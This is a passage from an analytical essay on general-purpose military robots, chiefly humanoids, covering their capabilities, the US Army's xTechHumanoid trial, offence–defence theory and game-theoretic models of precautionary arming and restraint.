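# General-purpose military robots: arms-race dynamics and whether restraint can be verified

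## What general-purpose military robots are and how far they have come

A general-purpose military robot is a mobile robot that can handle objects and do many different military tasks. Its owner can switch it between tasks by changing its software and equipment, without rebuilding it. Most current candidates are humanoids, robots about the size of an adult with two arms and two legs, which companies develop mainly for factories, warehouses and homes. A humanoid that carries boxes for a retailer could carry ammunition for an army. With different software and better hands, it could perhaps search a house or fire a rifle, though those tasks are much harder.

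The overlap matters because a country with many civilian humanoids might turn some of them into a military force at short notice, and its rivals might start preparing for that possibility. An arms race is a contest in which states build up or improve their forces in response to one another. Restraint is a state's decision, made alone or by agreement, not to develop, deploy or use a weapon, or to do so only within limits. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to an agreed limit.

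General-purpose robots raise three questions. The first is whether theories of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, predict that states will arm themselves with these robots as a precaution. The second is which of the robots' capabilities would make a conflict escalate. The third is whether anyone could check that states are complying with a limit on machines that may look the same in a factory and in a barracks.

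### General machines and specialised ones

Armies already use many robots, nearly all of them specialised. A bomb-disposal robot has tracks, a camera and an arm for handling explosives at a distance. An attack drone carries a warhead to a target, and a tracked carrier hauls supplies or wounded soldiers over rough ground. Engineers usually have to build a different machine for a very different job.

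The argument for giving military robots a human shape is that they could use places and tools already built for people. Defense One's *China’s military aims to harness the coming ‘ChatGPT for robotics’* (2025), an opinion essay, argues that a robot with two legs and two arms can switch between moving supplies, maintaining equipment and fighting as infantry. In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*, Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine who co-founded the robot maker Foundation Future Industries, likewise argues that vehicles, weapons and tools all suit the human body, so a humanoid could get into a Humvee, pick up an M4 rifle or stand behind a heavy machine gun. LeBlanc sells humanoids, and he was describing an aim. He says the use that has drawn the most excitement so far is aircraft maintenance, especially on drones.

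His argument is stronger for stairs, doors and hand tools than for weapons. An army that wants a robotic machine gun can mount the gun on a tracked vehicle, which is more stable than a humanoid. Humanoids' versatility also takes extra energy, because they have to keep their balance and run dozens of motors. Armies are also closer to buying specialised machines. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army awards XTech win to ABRIS DG unmanned support vehicle* describes a purpose-built ground vehicle that won a US Army contest in Germany in March 2026. The win brought access to a ten-year contract on an Army marketplace.

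Generality is a matter of degree, and it does not depend on having legs. A wheeled robot with two good arms and adaptable software could meet most of the definition, while a humanoid that can only walk and wave would fail it.

### The parts of the machine

The body consists of rigid limbs and joints. An actuator, which is a motor with gearing, turns each powered joint. The non-profit Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) built Alex, a humanoid with 29 joints, with funding from the US Navy's Office of Naval Research. Alex's actuators give way when an outside force pushes on a limb, according to Teknófilo's *El Ejército de EE. UU. apuesta por Alex, un robot humanoide*. This helps a robot withstand knocks and falls. The new actuators also cut weight. Local Pulse's *Meet Alex, IHMC’s Next Generation Humanoid Robot* (2025) reported that IHMC expected Alex to weigh 85 kilograms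 with its battery, compared with about 100 for its predecessor, Nadia.

Sensors and onboard computers let the robot perceive its surroundings and react without waiting for a distant server. The sensors and processors in one commercial humanoid, Alpha Bipedal, are not specific to weapons. The Robot Report lists six colour cameras, two depth sensors and six microphones in its head, force and torque sensors in its body, and processors from NVIDIA and Intel.

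The hardware can be re-tasked because it runs on a robotics foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on many tasks as a common base for new ones. The most discussed kind, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and readings from the joints, and outputs movement commands. Defense One gives the example of a robot that might pick a piece of fruit from a crowded table without training for that task. Developers can teach such systems by behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to reproduce a demonstrator's movements. Another method, diffusion policy, starts from random movements and refines them step by step into useful ones.

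Once one robot has a skill, its owner can send that skill wirelessly to other robots, which engineers call fleet learning. In principle, a state could give thousands of civilian robots a military skill this way. But someone would first have to develop a skill that works on those robots' hardware in mud, smoke and rubble.

The communications link carries video and sensor readings to a human operator and commands or software back to the robot. An enemy may jam the link or break into it.

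The last element is the tool or weapon. Alpha Bipedal accepts either five-fingered hands or simple grippers. Foundation Future Industries offers its Phantom robot for military use, and NextGen Defense describes it as able to carry more than 20 kilograms of "payload or weapons". The quality of the hands, which LeBlanc counts among the biggest hardware problems still to solve, affects what an inspector could find. If a robot can handle an ordinary rifle, the rifle can be stored separately and the robot will show no sign of it. A robot with clumsy hands needs a gun mount, which an inspector could look for.

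### Who controls the movements

In teleoperation, a human directs the robot's movements from a distance with a handheld controller or a virtual-reality headset. Under supervised autonomy, the human gives a goal or a command, the robot works out the movements, and the human watches and can step in. A fully autonomous robot carries out its task without a human supervising.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A robot that crosses a field and climbs a staircase by itself does not meet this definition if a person controls every shot.

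A robot's body shape does not determine how autonomous it is. IHMC told IEEE Spectrum that it designed its humanoid, Nadia, so that a person could teleoperate it directly where that worked best. The defence company Scout AI (2025) reports autonomy in a non-humanoid machine, and says it demonstrated a vision-language-action model on an unmanned ground vehicle using only cameras. Neither a ban on armed humanoids nor a ban on autonomous weapons would therefore cover both teleoperated humanoids and autonomous vehicles.

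The level of autonomy affects how many robots an army can use at once. If every robot needs a person at the controls, the number of trained operators limits the size of the force, and the main benefit is keeping soldiers out of danger. Under supervised autonomy, one soldier might direct several machines, and a large stock of robots would begin to add to the army's manpower.

### What the US Army's trial found

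The most concrete public evidence on humanoids in military work comes from xTechHumanoid, a prize contest that the US Army ran with the Humanoid Community of Collaboration, a cross-service group formed in December 2023. *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025) announced up to $490,000 in prizes and up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. Companies could enter a whole robot or a subsystem such as a power supply. These sums are tiny by the standards of military procurement. The Army was seeking information, and its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, described the programme as a way to survey the industry.

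*Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima’s Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026) mentions reconnaissance, ordnance disposal and logistics as possible jobs for the robots. TecnoAndroid's *Robot umanoide Alex tra i vincitori della sfida dell’Esercito USA* adds firefighting, maintenance, clearing obstacles, and possible offensive and defensive roles in cities.

The Army chose ten finalists from the contest's 103 submissions, according to Kent's *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*. Nine of them demonstrated their technology at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia on 9 and 10 September 2026, and the Army named five winners on 11 September. IHMC won with Alex, the only complete robot among the five. ACES Group and Hydroplane won with power systems, Ras Labs with touch sensors for fingertips, and Velocity Explorations with software that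 turns a commander's intent into actions for a robot. Channel 24's *Військові гуманоїди виходять із лабораторій* presents the result as a list of unsolved problems, which seems fair, since a humanoid still needs longer-lasting power, better hands and a way to understand orders.

Robert Griffin, who leads the Alex team, told Military Times that the Army's individual requirements went beyond the state of the art, giving the example of a robot that runs at 28 miles per hour with a load of 50 pounds and operates for 24 hours. These figures are a contestant's account of what the Army wanted, and he may have picked a severe combination to make his point. The table compares them with manufacturers' figures. Centrum.cz's *Armáda USA vybrala humanoida Alex pro místa, kde vojákům hrozí smrt* collects most of these, and the battery life of Atlas, an industrial humanoid, comes from the data sheet of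 its maker, Boston Dynamics (2026).

| | Speed | Load | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin's example | 28 mph (12.5 m/s) | 50 lb (23 kg) | 24 hours |
| Alex (IHMC) | over 1.5 m/s (3.4 mph) | over 15 kg (33 lb) | over 2 hours |
| Atlas (Boston Dynamics) | not given | 30 kg (66 lb) | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting |
| Figure 03 (Figure AI) | 1.2 m/s (2.7 mph) | 20 kg (44 lb) | 5 hours |

By IHMC's minimum figures, Alex reaches about an eighth of the speed in Griffin's example, carries two-thirds of the load and has a twelfth of the endurance.

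The gap in speed looks the hardest to close. Twenty-eight miles per hour is about the peak speed of the fastest human sprinters, and Fox News describes a research humanoid that runs at up to about 7.3 miles per hour. But few of the jobs on the Army's list require sprinting, and Alex, which moves at a brisk human walking pace, could keep up with soldiers on foot over easy ground.

The load alone is within reach, since Atlas can carry more than 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms), according to its maker. Cheaper machines may carry far less. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Humanoid Robots* (2024) lists the G1, a humanoid announced by the Chinese company Unitree, at $16,000 with a carrying capacity of two to three kilograms. The number of humanoids is therefore a poor measure of military usefulness unless machines like the G1 are counted separately from machines like Atlas.

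Endurance depends on whether the robot works near a power supply. Atlas changes its own battery in three minutes, and a flat battery recharges in an hour and a half, so with two batteries and a wall socket it could lift almost continuously. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics wants the next version of Digit, its warehouse humanoid, to work more than 20 hours a day with rapid charging. In the field, where soldiers have no wall socket, Alex would need about a dozen charged batteries a day at two hours each, and IHMC has not published the conditions behind the two-hour figure. Hydroplane proposes a hydrogen fuel cell instead, a smaller version of a 10-kilowatt unit it designed for the Marine Corps. The Army tested whether the cell could power a humanoid, but Hydroplane has yet to run a robot directly on it.

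Alex's performance at Quantico was modest. In the competition video that Military Times describes, the robot walked through a field following voice commands, then crossed woodland and gravel under remote control. It grasped a small shovel and began to dig, but tried and failed to pour the dirt into a bucket. It eventually collapsed, and people took it away on a gurney. The schedule in NCMS's *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9* gave IHMC 40 minutes for its field demonstration, too short to test even the two hours.

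Alex had walked better in May 2026, when it crossed gravel, slippery surfaces and uneven paving without cables for the Office of Naval Research. But TecnoAndroid points out that IHMC still treats opening a door and searching the building behind it as a development goal, and a human shape should help most with that job. The published specifications describe the general platform, and Teknófilo cautions that they do not show how a version with ballistic protection would perform on a mission. Neither the Army nor IHMC has confirmed that Alex carries a weapon. Griffin opposes letting such robots make life-or-death decisions because people can easily confuse or manipulate current AI models.

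One collapse is weak evidence about a whole technology. The makers of Atlas, Figure 03 and Digit were not on the Quantico schedule, and the contest rules excluded vendors that already had government contracts for related work. Manufacturers' figures are not a reliable substitute, because nobody has shown that the companies measure speed, load or battery life in the same way. *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, from the US standards institute NIST, proposes a new benchmark and names the DARPA Robotics Challenge as the last rigorous comparison between humanoids. NIST designed the tests for that Pentagon contest in 2013 and 2014. Until someone runs such tests again, estimates of how far the best commercial humanoid is from being a useful assistant to soldiers will be informed guesses.

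Evidence on arms races and restraint is even thinner. No one has yet seen how large numbers of humanoids would affect a battlefield, and a Reuters review published in September 2026 found no sign of an armed humanoid in an operational Chinese unit. Predictions about whether states will race to acquire these machines, or could agree not to, therefore have to rely on theory and on comparisons with drones, tracked robots and older weapons that have civilian counterparts. Each comparison holds only where the technologies are alike. Attack drones can show how quickly an army adopts a cheap unmanned weapon, but unlike humanoids, they do not also do civilian work such as stacking boxes in a warehouse.

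## What offence–defence theory predicts

States have no world government to protect them, so each must judge for itself what its neighbours might do. A state that fears attack builds up its power. Its neighbours then feel less safe and build up theirs, and this can happen even if none of them wants to conquer anyone. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950).

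In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asks when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. Inside a country, he points out, people can often make themselves safer without endangering others. Bars on the windows of a house, for example, give only burglars reason to worry. States find this harder. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

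Jervis reproduces part of a 1903 British army memo that shows how this leads to arming as a precaution. It concerned railways that could carry troops near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, they would each spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The memo therefore favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. Both governments might have liked that outcome best, a situation that game theorists call an assurance game. An army staff could write much the same memo today about a rival's robot factories, with the same omission.

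### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis's answer depends on two variables. The offence–defence balance is whether it is easier to take another state's territory or to hold one's own. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

The offence–defence balance affects arms races by changing how much a state must spend to offset its rival's build-up. Suppose one state adds $100 million to its forces and its rival can offset this by spending $50 million. If both keep responding at that rate, the first state adds $25 million, the rival adds $12.5 million, and the build-up dies out at about $200 million in total. But if offsetting $100 million costs $150 million, each round is larger than the last. These figures are invented, but they follow Jervis's reasoning about why states can probably avoid an arms race when defence has the advantage.

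The balance also affects what happens in a crisis, when states must rely on the forces they already have. If the side that strikes first is likely to win, a state that merely fears an attack has a reason to launch one. If waiting behind defences is better, both sides can wait.

Distinguishability matters because a state that can buy purely defensive weapons can protect itself without threatening anyone. It can also show peaceful intentions through what it buys, and it gets some warning when a rival starts buying offensive weapons. Jervis combined distinguishability with the offence–defence balance to describe four possible worlds.

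| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": states that only want safety buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best protection | A milder security dilemma: states threaten each other somewhat, but all of them can often be reasonably safe |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible: states have to watch what their rivals buy | "Doubly stable": states have little reason to buy offensive weapons, and those that do reveal their plans |

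According to Jervis, no historical case completely fits the doubly dangerous world, though Europe before 1914 came close. He thinks most periods in history have resembled the world with a milder security dilemma. Fortifications and obstacles usually made attack harder than defence, but states also kept armies and mobile guns that could support an attack.

### Why offensive and defensive robots look alike

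General-purpose military robots belong in the top row of the table. A humanoid that can guard a stairwell can probably use the same legs, cameras and rifle to climb one and attack. Counting a neighbour's robots would therefore reveal little about whether the neighbour planned to hold its own buildings or storm someone else's.

Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars faced a similar problem with tanks and guns, and Jervis draws on their debates for signs that a weapon suits attack. The main sign is mobility, since fixed defences such as forts cannot be used to invade. Jervis considers limited mobility ambiguous, but he thinks short-range aircraft and missiles help defenders more than attackers because they cannot reach deep into enemy territory. Current humanoids have a similar limitation because their batteries last only a few hours. A robot guarding a building on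 its own side of the border could recharge from the mains, while an invading robot would need trucks to bring it charged batteries. This favours defenders for now, but better batteries would reduce the advantage.

Jervis also writes that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Robots could make surprise possible if their conversion time, the time a state needs to turn civilian robots into usable military ones, is short. Jervis assumed that a state preparing to attack would first have to acquire offensive weapons, and that its neighbours would notice because this is slow and hard to disguise. A state that already had thousands of capable robots in warehouses might need only weapons and new software, so its neighbours would get much less warning. However, a short conversion time could also let a state under attack raise a defensive force quickly, so it might feel safe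 keeping fewer military robots in peacetime.

Some forces fight well only on their own soil, which makes them defensive in practice. Jervis's examples include citizen militias, which may lack the will to conquer anyone, and guerrillas who rely on local civilians for support. Morale would not limit a robot, and with power, maps and a working communications link, it could patrol a foreign city about as well as one at home. A country that replaced its militia with robots would therefore lose one of the clearer signs that its army was for defence.

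Jervis also tests whether a weapon favours the attacker by considering which side would want it if the other had none. In 1940 Germany needed tanks to break through the French lines, whether or not France had any. France could have used tanks to stop the German advance, but would not have needed them if Germany had had none. Jervis concludes that tanks were worth more to the attacker. The result is less clear for robots. An attacker facing only human soldiers would want them to clear buildings without risking its own troops, and a defender with too few recruits would want them to guard a long border.

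### Which side robots would help

Robots are much harder to assign to a column of the table. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn gives reasons why autonomous weapons in general could favour either attackers or defenders. Autonomous vehicles could help attackers by carrying supplies to advancing forces, and wars might be easier to start if fewer soldiers had to risk their lives. But autonomous machines often fail in unfamiliar conditions, and defenders have more control over the battlefield, so they can arrange it to confuse an attacker's machines. Kallenborn adds that defensive weapons are likely to be cheaper because they do not have to move.

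That last argument does not work well for humanoids, since mobility is much of what the buyer pays for. A defender can hold a corridor with a gun and a camera bolted to the wall, but an attacker has to get through the door and up the stairs. So if humanoids ever fight well, their legs and hands may be worth more to the attacker. Defenders might get more from humanoids that dig trenches, carry ammunition and repair equipment than from ones that fight.

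Holding territory after a battle could matter as much as taking it. Jervis observes that conquest usually gets harder as an attacker advances, partly because captured land needs garrison troops. General-purpose robots might eventually reduce that need by standing at checkpoints, searching vehicles and patrolling streets, which attack drones cannot do nearly as well. This work is demanding because the robots would have to deal with crowds of hostile civilians, and no one has demonstrated a robot that can do anything like it. But their potential use in occupation is the strongest reason to think that general-purpose robots could help attackers in a way that today's specialised machines do not.

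Geography may matter more than any of this. An attacker can move only a few troops at a time across a sea or a mountain range, and they are vulnerable while they cross. Robots would have to make the same crossing. *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, by Cogan and Panda, examines aerial drones in the defence of Taiwan and concludes that they can strengthen the defender by raising an invader's losses and complicating its logistics. It says this advantage depends on affordable procurement, resilient production and changes in how Taiwan's forces fight. The effect of humanoids should also depend on local conditions. The same robot might help the defender of an island but the attacker across an open land border, so robots may not favour the same side everywhere.

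### Measuring the balance as a cost ratio

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, responded to critics who said the balance had no agreed definition and nobody could measure it. They defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio means a stronger defence.

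Suppose a country spends $100 million defending a border region, and an attacker would need $300 million worth of forces to take it. The ratio of attack cost to defence cost is 3. If robots halve the cost of attack, to $150 million, and cut the cost of an equally good defence by two thirds, to about $33 million, the ratio rises to 4.5. Attack has become cheaper, but the balance has moved towards defence because the defender's costs fell by a larger proportion. The table also shows the opposite case, in which robots cut the attacker's costs by two thirds and the defender's by half.

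| Invented case | Defender's cost | Attacker's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without robots | $100 million | $300 million | 3 |
| Robots save the defender more | $33 million | $150 million | 4.5 |
| Robots save the attacker more | $50 million | $100 million | 2 |

Whether robots favour offence depends on what they do for the defender as well as the attacker. They don't necessarily favour offence just because they make an invasion cheaper or save the attacker's soldiers.

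The ratio can also mislead in the other direction, because a country can become easier to conquer when the balance shifts towards defence if it cuts its own forces too far. If the defender in the second case cuts its forces to $33 million, an attacker can take the region for about $150 million, half the original cost. If the defender keeps spending $100 million and the ratio stays at 4.5, the attacker needs $450 million.

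A cost ratio also differs from the better-known rule that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that attackers do not always need such an advantage. A headcount would be even less informative for robots, because humanoids differ so much in what they can carry.

Nobody can yet calculate the ratio for humanoids, because nobody knows what it costs to take a building defended by robots compared with a similar one defended by soldiers. The definition is still useful because it identifies what armies would have to measure in trials. The US Army's contest at Quantico did not measure these costs, since no robot had to fight for a position.

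### How the balance could shift as robot forces grow

The balance may also depend on how many robots both sides have. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study how the expected result of an attack changes as both sides' investments grow. They use a contest success function, a formula that relates the expected result to each side's investment. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, growth helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

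An invented example, simpler than their models, shows how this can happen. Suppose a mountain border has one hidden pass. An attack succeeds if the attacker finds the pass and the defender has not found and blocked it. Both sides spend the same amount on searching, so each has the same probability *p* of finding the pass. The searches are independent, so the chance of a successful attack is *p* × (1 − *p*).

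| Each side's chance of finding the pass | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% |

When both sides search very little, the attacker usually fails to find the pass. More searching helps the attacker at first, because the defender still misses the pass half the time. Once both sides search thoroughly, the defender has nearly always blocked it.

This reasoning suits general-purpose robots because a humanoid that does a soldier's job mainly adds to the number of soldiers. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that scaling effects may help explain how AI affects security when it essentially scales up existing capabilities. If two neighbouring countries each had a few thousand good robots, an attacker might use them to probe more places than the defender could watch. If each had several hundred thousand, the defender might watch every road and occupy every important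 building. Nobody knows at what number the advantage would shift from attacker to defender, or whether it would shift at all.

The mountain example leaves out an important advantage for the attacker, who can concentrate forces at one point while the defender has to guard every point. Large numbers help the defender only if it also has reserves that can reach the point of attack in time. In the example, both sides also build up together, but a country with a big robot industry might have a large force while its neighbour's was still small. The theory's prediction about two large forces would not apply until the neighbour caught up.

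If robots scale in this way, a limit on numbers could make a successful attack more likely. In the example, a limit that kept both sides at 50% would hold them at the point where an attack is most likely to succeed. A much lower limit would reduce the danger, but so would no limit, provided both sides kept building at the same rate. Anyone negotiating a cap on military robots would need some idea of whether the cap was above or below that point.

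### Whether technology sets the balance

Keir Lieber, a political scientist, doubts that technology usually has such clear effects. In *War and the Engineers* (2005), he tested the common view that better mobility favours attackers and better firepower favours defenders. He found that railways, artillery and small arms, and tanks did not shift the balance as the theory predicts. Nuclear weapons did change the nature of war between the states that had them, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing for military advantage.

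Mobility does not always favour the attacker, as railways show. An army could use its own railways to reach the border quickly, but it could not take them across. Russia also used a wider gauge than its neighbours, which Jervis describes as a complication for any attacker, including Russia. Robots need electricity, spare parts and reliable communications, so they may depend on home infrastructure in a similar way. Their mobility alone therefore does not settle whether they help attackers or defenders.

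In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. Under what he calls the modern system, attackers use cover, spread out and advance in small groups while other troops pin the enemy down with gunfire. Defenders place their forces in depth and keep reserves. In March 1918 the German army used such methods to break through British lines with weapons broadly similar to those that had produced years of deadlock. In Operation Goodwood, in Normandy in July 1944, the British attacked with far more tanks and air support than the Germans had but failed to break through their deep defences.

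Glaser and Kaufmann assume that each side uses its forces about as well as it can, and they treat differences in skill as a separate cause of victory or defeat. This is a reasonable way to keep the definition clear, but if armies differ a great deal in skill, nobody can tell from the offence–defence balance who would win a particular war.

Robots may blur the line that Biddle draws between technology and skill. An army has to train every new soldier to use cover, whereas fleet learning could in principle copy that skill to every robot. Good small-unit tactics would then depend partly on software. Commanders would still have to coordinate robots with artillery, aircraft and human soldiers, which is the harder part of the modern system. But copying a skill could change the quality of a whole force in days with no outward sign, making the balance even harder for a rival to estimate.

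In his work on cyber conflict, Lohn collected nine arguments that offence has the advantage and nine that defence does, and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others. He thinks defining one overall balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that it is more useful to ask how a new technology shifts the existing balance. This seems right for robots too, since they might help an attacker clear a building and help a defender supply a trench. Averaging the two effects would not help a commander in either situation.

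These criticisms weaken any confident claim that robots will favour attackers or defenders, but the question still matters. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, and that shifts in the offence–defence balance greatly affect the risk of war. If so, even a rough estimate of the balance at a particular border would be useful.

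### What leaders believe about the balance

Governments act on their beliefs about the offence–defence balance, which can be badly wrong. Historians and political scientists use "cult of the offensive" for the widespread belief before 1914 that attackers had a large advantage. Jervis traces this belief to Bismarck's wars, which had been quick and decisive, with fairly low losses. European leaders assumed the next war would be similar. They spent heavily on arms, reacted sharply to each other's increases, and thought whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation.

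Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that Europe before the First World War would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. In the same crisis, these governments behaved differently at sea, where they did not expect the side that attacked first to win. Naval commanders knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it very hard to attack a fleet in port, so each navy prepared to defend itself when the war began.

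Lieber later challenged this account in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), arguing that German leaders did not expect a short and easy war and chose to fight anyway. If he is right about Germany, mistaken beliefs about offence explain less of 1914 than Jervis thought. The contrast with the navies still gives Jervis some support, but it is only one comparison, and the two services also had different jobs.

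States can also overestimate defence. After the First World War, Britain and France expected defence to keep its advantage, so they thought they could safely be relaxed about German rearmament. That might have worked with a German government that wanted only security, but it left them poorly prepared for one that wanted conquest and was looking for ways around their defences.

Leaders today have very little evidence for judging humanoids. Manufacturers publish impressive videos and have an interest in exaggerating. A general who had seen only those videos would form a very different view from one who had seen only IHMC's humanoid, Alex, collapse at Quantico. Since no army has fought a war with large numbers of humanoids, a government could wrongly believe for years that they favour attackers, as European governments believed of the weapons of their time before 1914.

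This makes the theory harder to use for prediction. If beliefs drive arms races, analysts would have to know both what robots can do and what military planners think they can do, and planners usually keep their assessments secret.

### The rival prediction of offensive realism

Offensive realists think the offence–defence balance matters much less than Jervis does. John Mearsheimer, the best-known of them, argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state can never be certain what its rivals intend, and that a great power is safest when it is as strong as it can be. On this view, great powers will acquire military robots if robots make them stronger, even when defence is easy and their rivals seem peaceful, because a peaceful rival may have a different government in ten years.

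Jervis accepts that leaders cannot bind their successors, but he thinks states can sometimes cooperate anyway. He cites the naval agreements of 1922, in which Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each side became less able to attack the other and safer near home. An offensive realist would answer that the arrangement did not last. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty and attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

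Offence–defence theory and offensive realism both predict that states will arm if robots seem to favour attackers and nobody can tell offensive robots from defensive ones, so an early build-up would not show which theory is right. But if it became clear that robots favoured defenders, offence–defence theory predicts that states which mainly want security would buy fewer robots or stop reacting to each other's purchases. Offensive realism predicts that great powers would keep buying for as long as more robots brought them more power.

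### When states should be expected to arm

In a precautionary build-up, a state arms because a rival might acquire a capability, before the rival has it or before anyone has shown that it works. Offence–defence theory predicts such a build-up in military robots if leaders believe that robots will favour attackers and that a rival could convert its civilian robots faster than their own state could respond. Offensive and defensive robots look alike, so the rival could not easily reassure these leaders by pointing to the kind of robots it had bought.

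Little evidence currently supports either belief. A state risks little by waiting while humanoids remain clumsy and short of power, so the theory predicts hedging more than a race. States could hedge by running trials, writing military software, and making sure domestic factories could produce robots in wartime. A convincing demonstration that humanoids can take and hold buildings would change this quickly.

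Some states can safely wait longer than others before responding to a possible threat. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself, while Austria was surrounded by strong powers and had to react to smaller signs of danger. By the same reasoning, a small country that shares a land border with a large robot producer should arm earlier than a large country across an ocean. It should also care more about its neighbour's civilian robots, since it would have less time to respond if the neighbour converted them to military use.

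Nuclear weapons reduce the pressure on the states that have them. Jervis argues that secure nuclear forces have much the same effect as a strong defence, because an attacker expects to be destroyed in return. Robots would not change that unless they put the nuclear forces at risk. China and the United States therefore each have little reason to fear that the other will invade their homeland with humanoids. They have more reason to worry about fighting over places such as Taiwan, because nuclear deterrence does not rule out smaller conflicts away from home.

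States could also escape some of the dilemma if other countries could tell from their other equipment what their robots were for. Jervis describes a similar possibility with nuclear missile submarines, whose missiles are of little use against enemy submarines. Attacking those takes specialised anti-submarine weapons, so a state could show restraint by not building them, however many missiles it had. For robots, the equivalent might be the trucks, mobile generators and landing ships that an invader would need to move thousands of machines across a border and keep them charged. A country with many robots and little of this equipment could do far more with them at home than abroad. This evidence would be weak on land, where an army can requisition civilian trucks, but stronger across a sea, because ships that can land a large force on a defended coast are expensive, slow to build and hard to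 hide.

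## Models of precautionary arming

Jervis explained why a state that wants only safety might arm, but not how much it would have to distrust its rival before doing so. Simple models let us calculate that level of distrust. Nobody has measured the relevant quantities for military robots, so the payoffs, robot numbers and costs below are illustrative, except where they come from historical or experimental results.

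### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two neighbouring countries each decide whether to build a force of military robots, without seeing what the other decides. The table shows how much one of them values each outcome, and the other country's values are the same.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Arming** | 3 | 2 |

This is the assurance game, which the British railway memo of 1903 overlooked. Neither country wants to exploit the other. Each would hold back if it knew its rival would too, because 4 is better than 3, but would arm if it expected its rival to arm, because 2 is better than 0.

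A government is usually unsure whether its rival will restrain itself. If the chance that it will is *p*, the government's own restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only if 4*p* > *p* + 2, which requires *p* > 2/3. A country that is 60% sure of its rival's restraint should therefore arm, even though both would be better off if neither did.

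The threshold depends heavily on the payoff to a country that restrains itself alone. If that payoff is −4 instead of 0, the country needs to be at least 6/7 (about 86%) sure that its rival will also show restraint. If it is 1, the threshold falls to 1/2. This payoff depends largely on the offence–defence balance. Restraining alone would be disastrous if robots could seize a city before the defender had any robots of its own, but much less harmful if mines, artillery and human soldiers could hold the robots off for a few months.

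Raising the reward for arming alone from 3 to 3.8 pushes the threshold up to 91%. If the reward exceeds 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which arming is the better choice whatever the rival does, so trust no longer helps.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, give a general formula. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and of mutual arming at 0. Write *A* for the value of arming alone on this scale, and *L* for the loss from restraint alone. Restraint can then be an equilibrium only if each country puts the chance that its rival is bound to arm at no more than

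1 / (1 + *L* / (1 − *A*))

The payoffs in the table correspond to *A* = 1/2 and *L* = 1, which again means a country can tolerate at most a 1/3 chance that its rival will arm.

Their analysis also shows that each country must trust the other if both are to avoid arming. Suppose a small country distrusts its larger neighbour, although everyone knows the small country is peaceful. The small country arms out of fear, and the neighbour, expecting this, arms as well, even though it never doubted the small country's intentions. Even strong mutual trust does not guarantee restraint when both decide at the same time, because both will arm if each expects the other to.

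The trust needed for restraint also depends heavily on how much the two countries gain from it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the same kind of game to a race between states to build superintelligent AI. Their payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraint alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They set the reward for mutual restraint so high because, they argue, such a race could start a great-power war, end in loss of control of the AI, or destroy democracy in the winning country. A humanoid that carries ammunition poses no comparable danger to the country that builds it. States therefore have less to gain by avoiding a race in robots, and would need more trust to do so.

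### Whether states can reassure each other

Governments can often watch what their rivals do before deciding whether to arm. Suppose one country moves first, and a peaceful rival arms only if it thinks the first country has armed. If the first country arms, its rival is certain to arm too, so arming is worth 2 instead of a possible 3. The first country therefore needs to be only 50% sure that its rival is peaceful for restraint to be the better choice.

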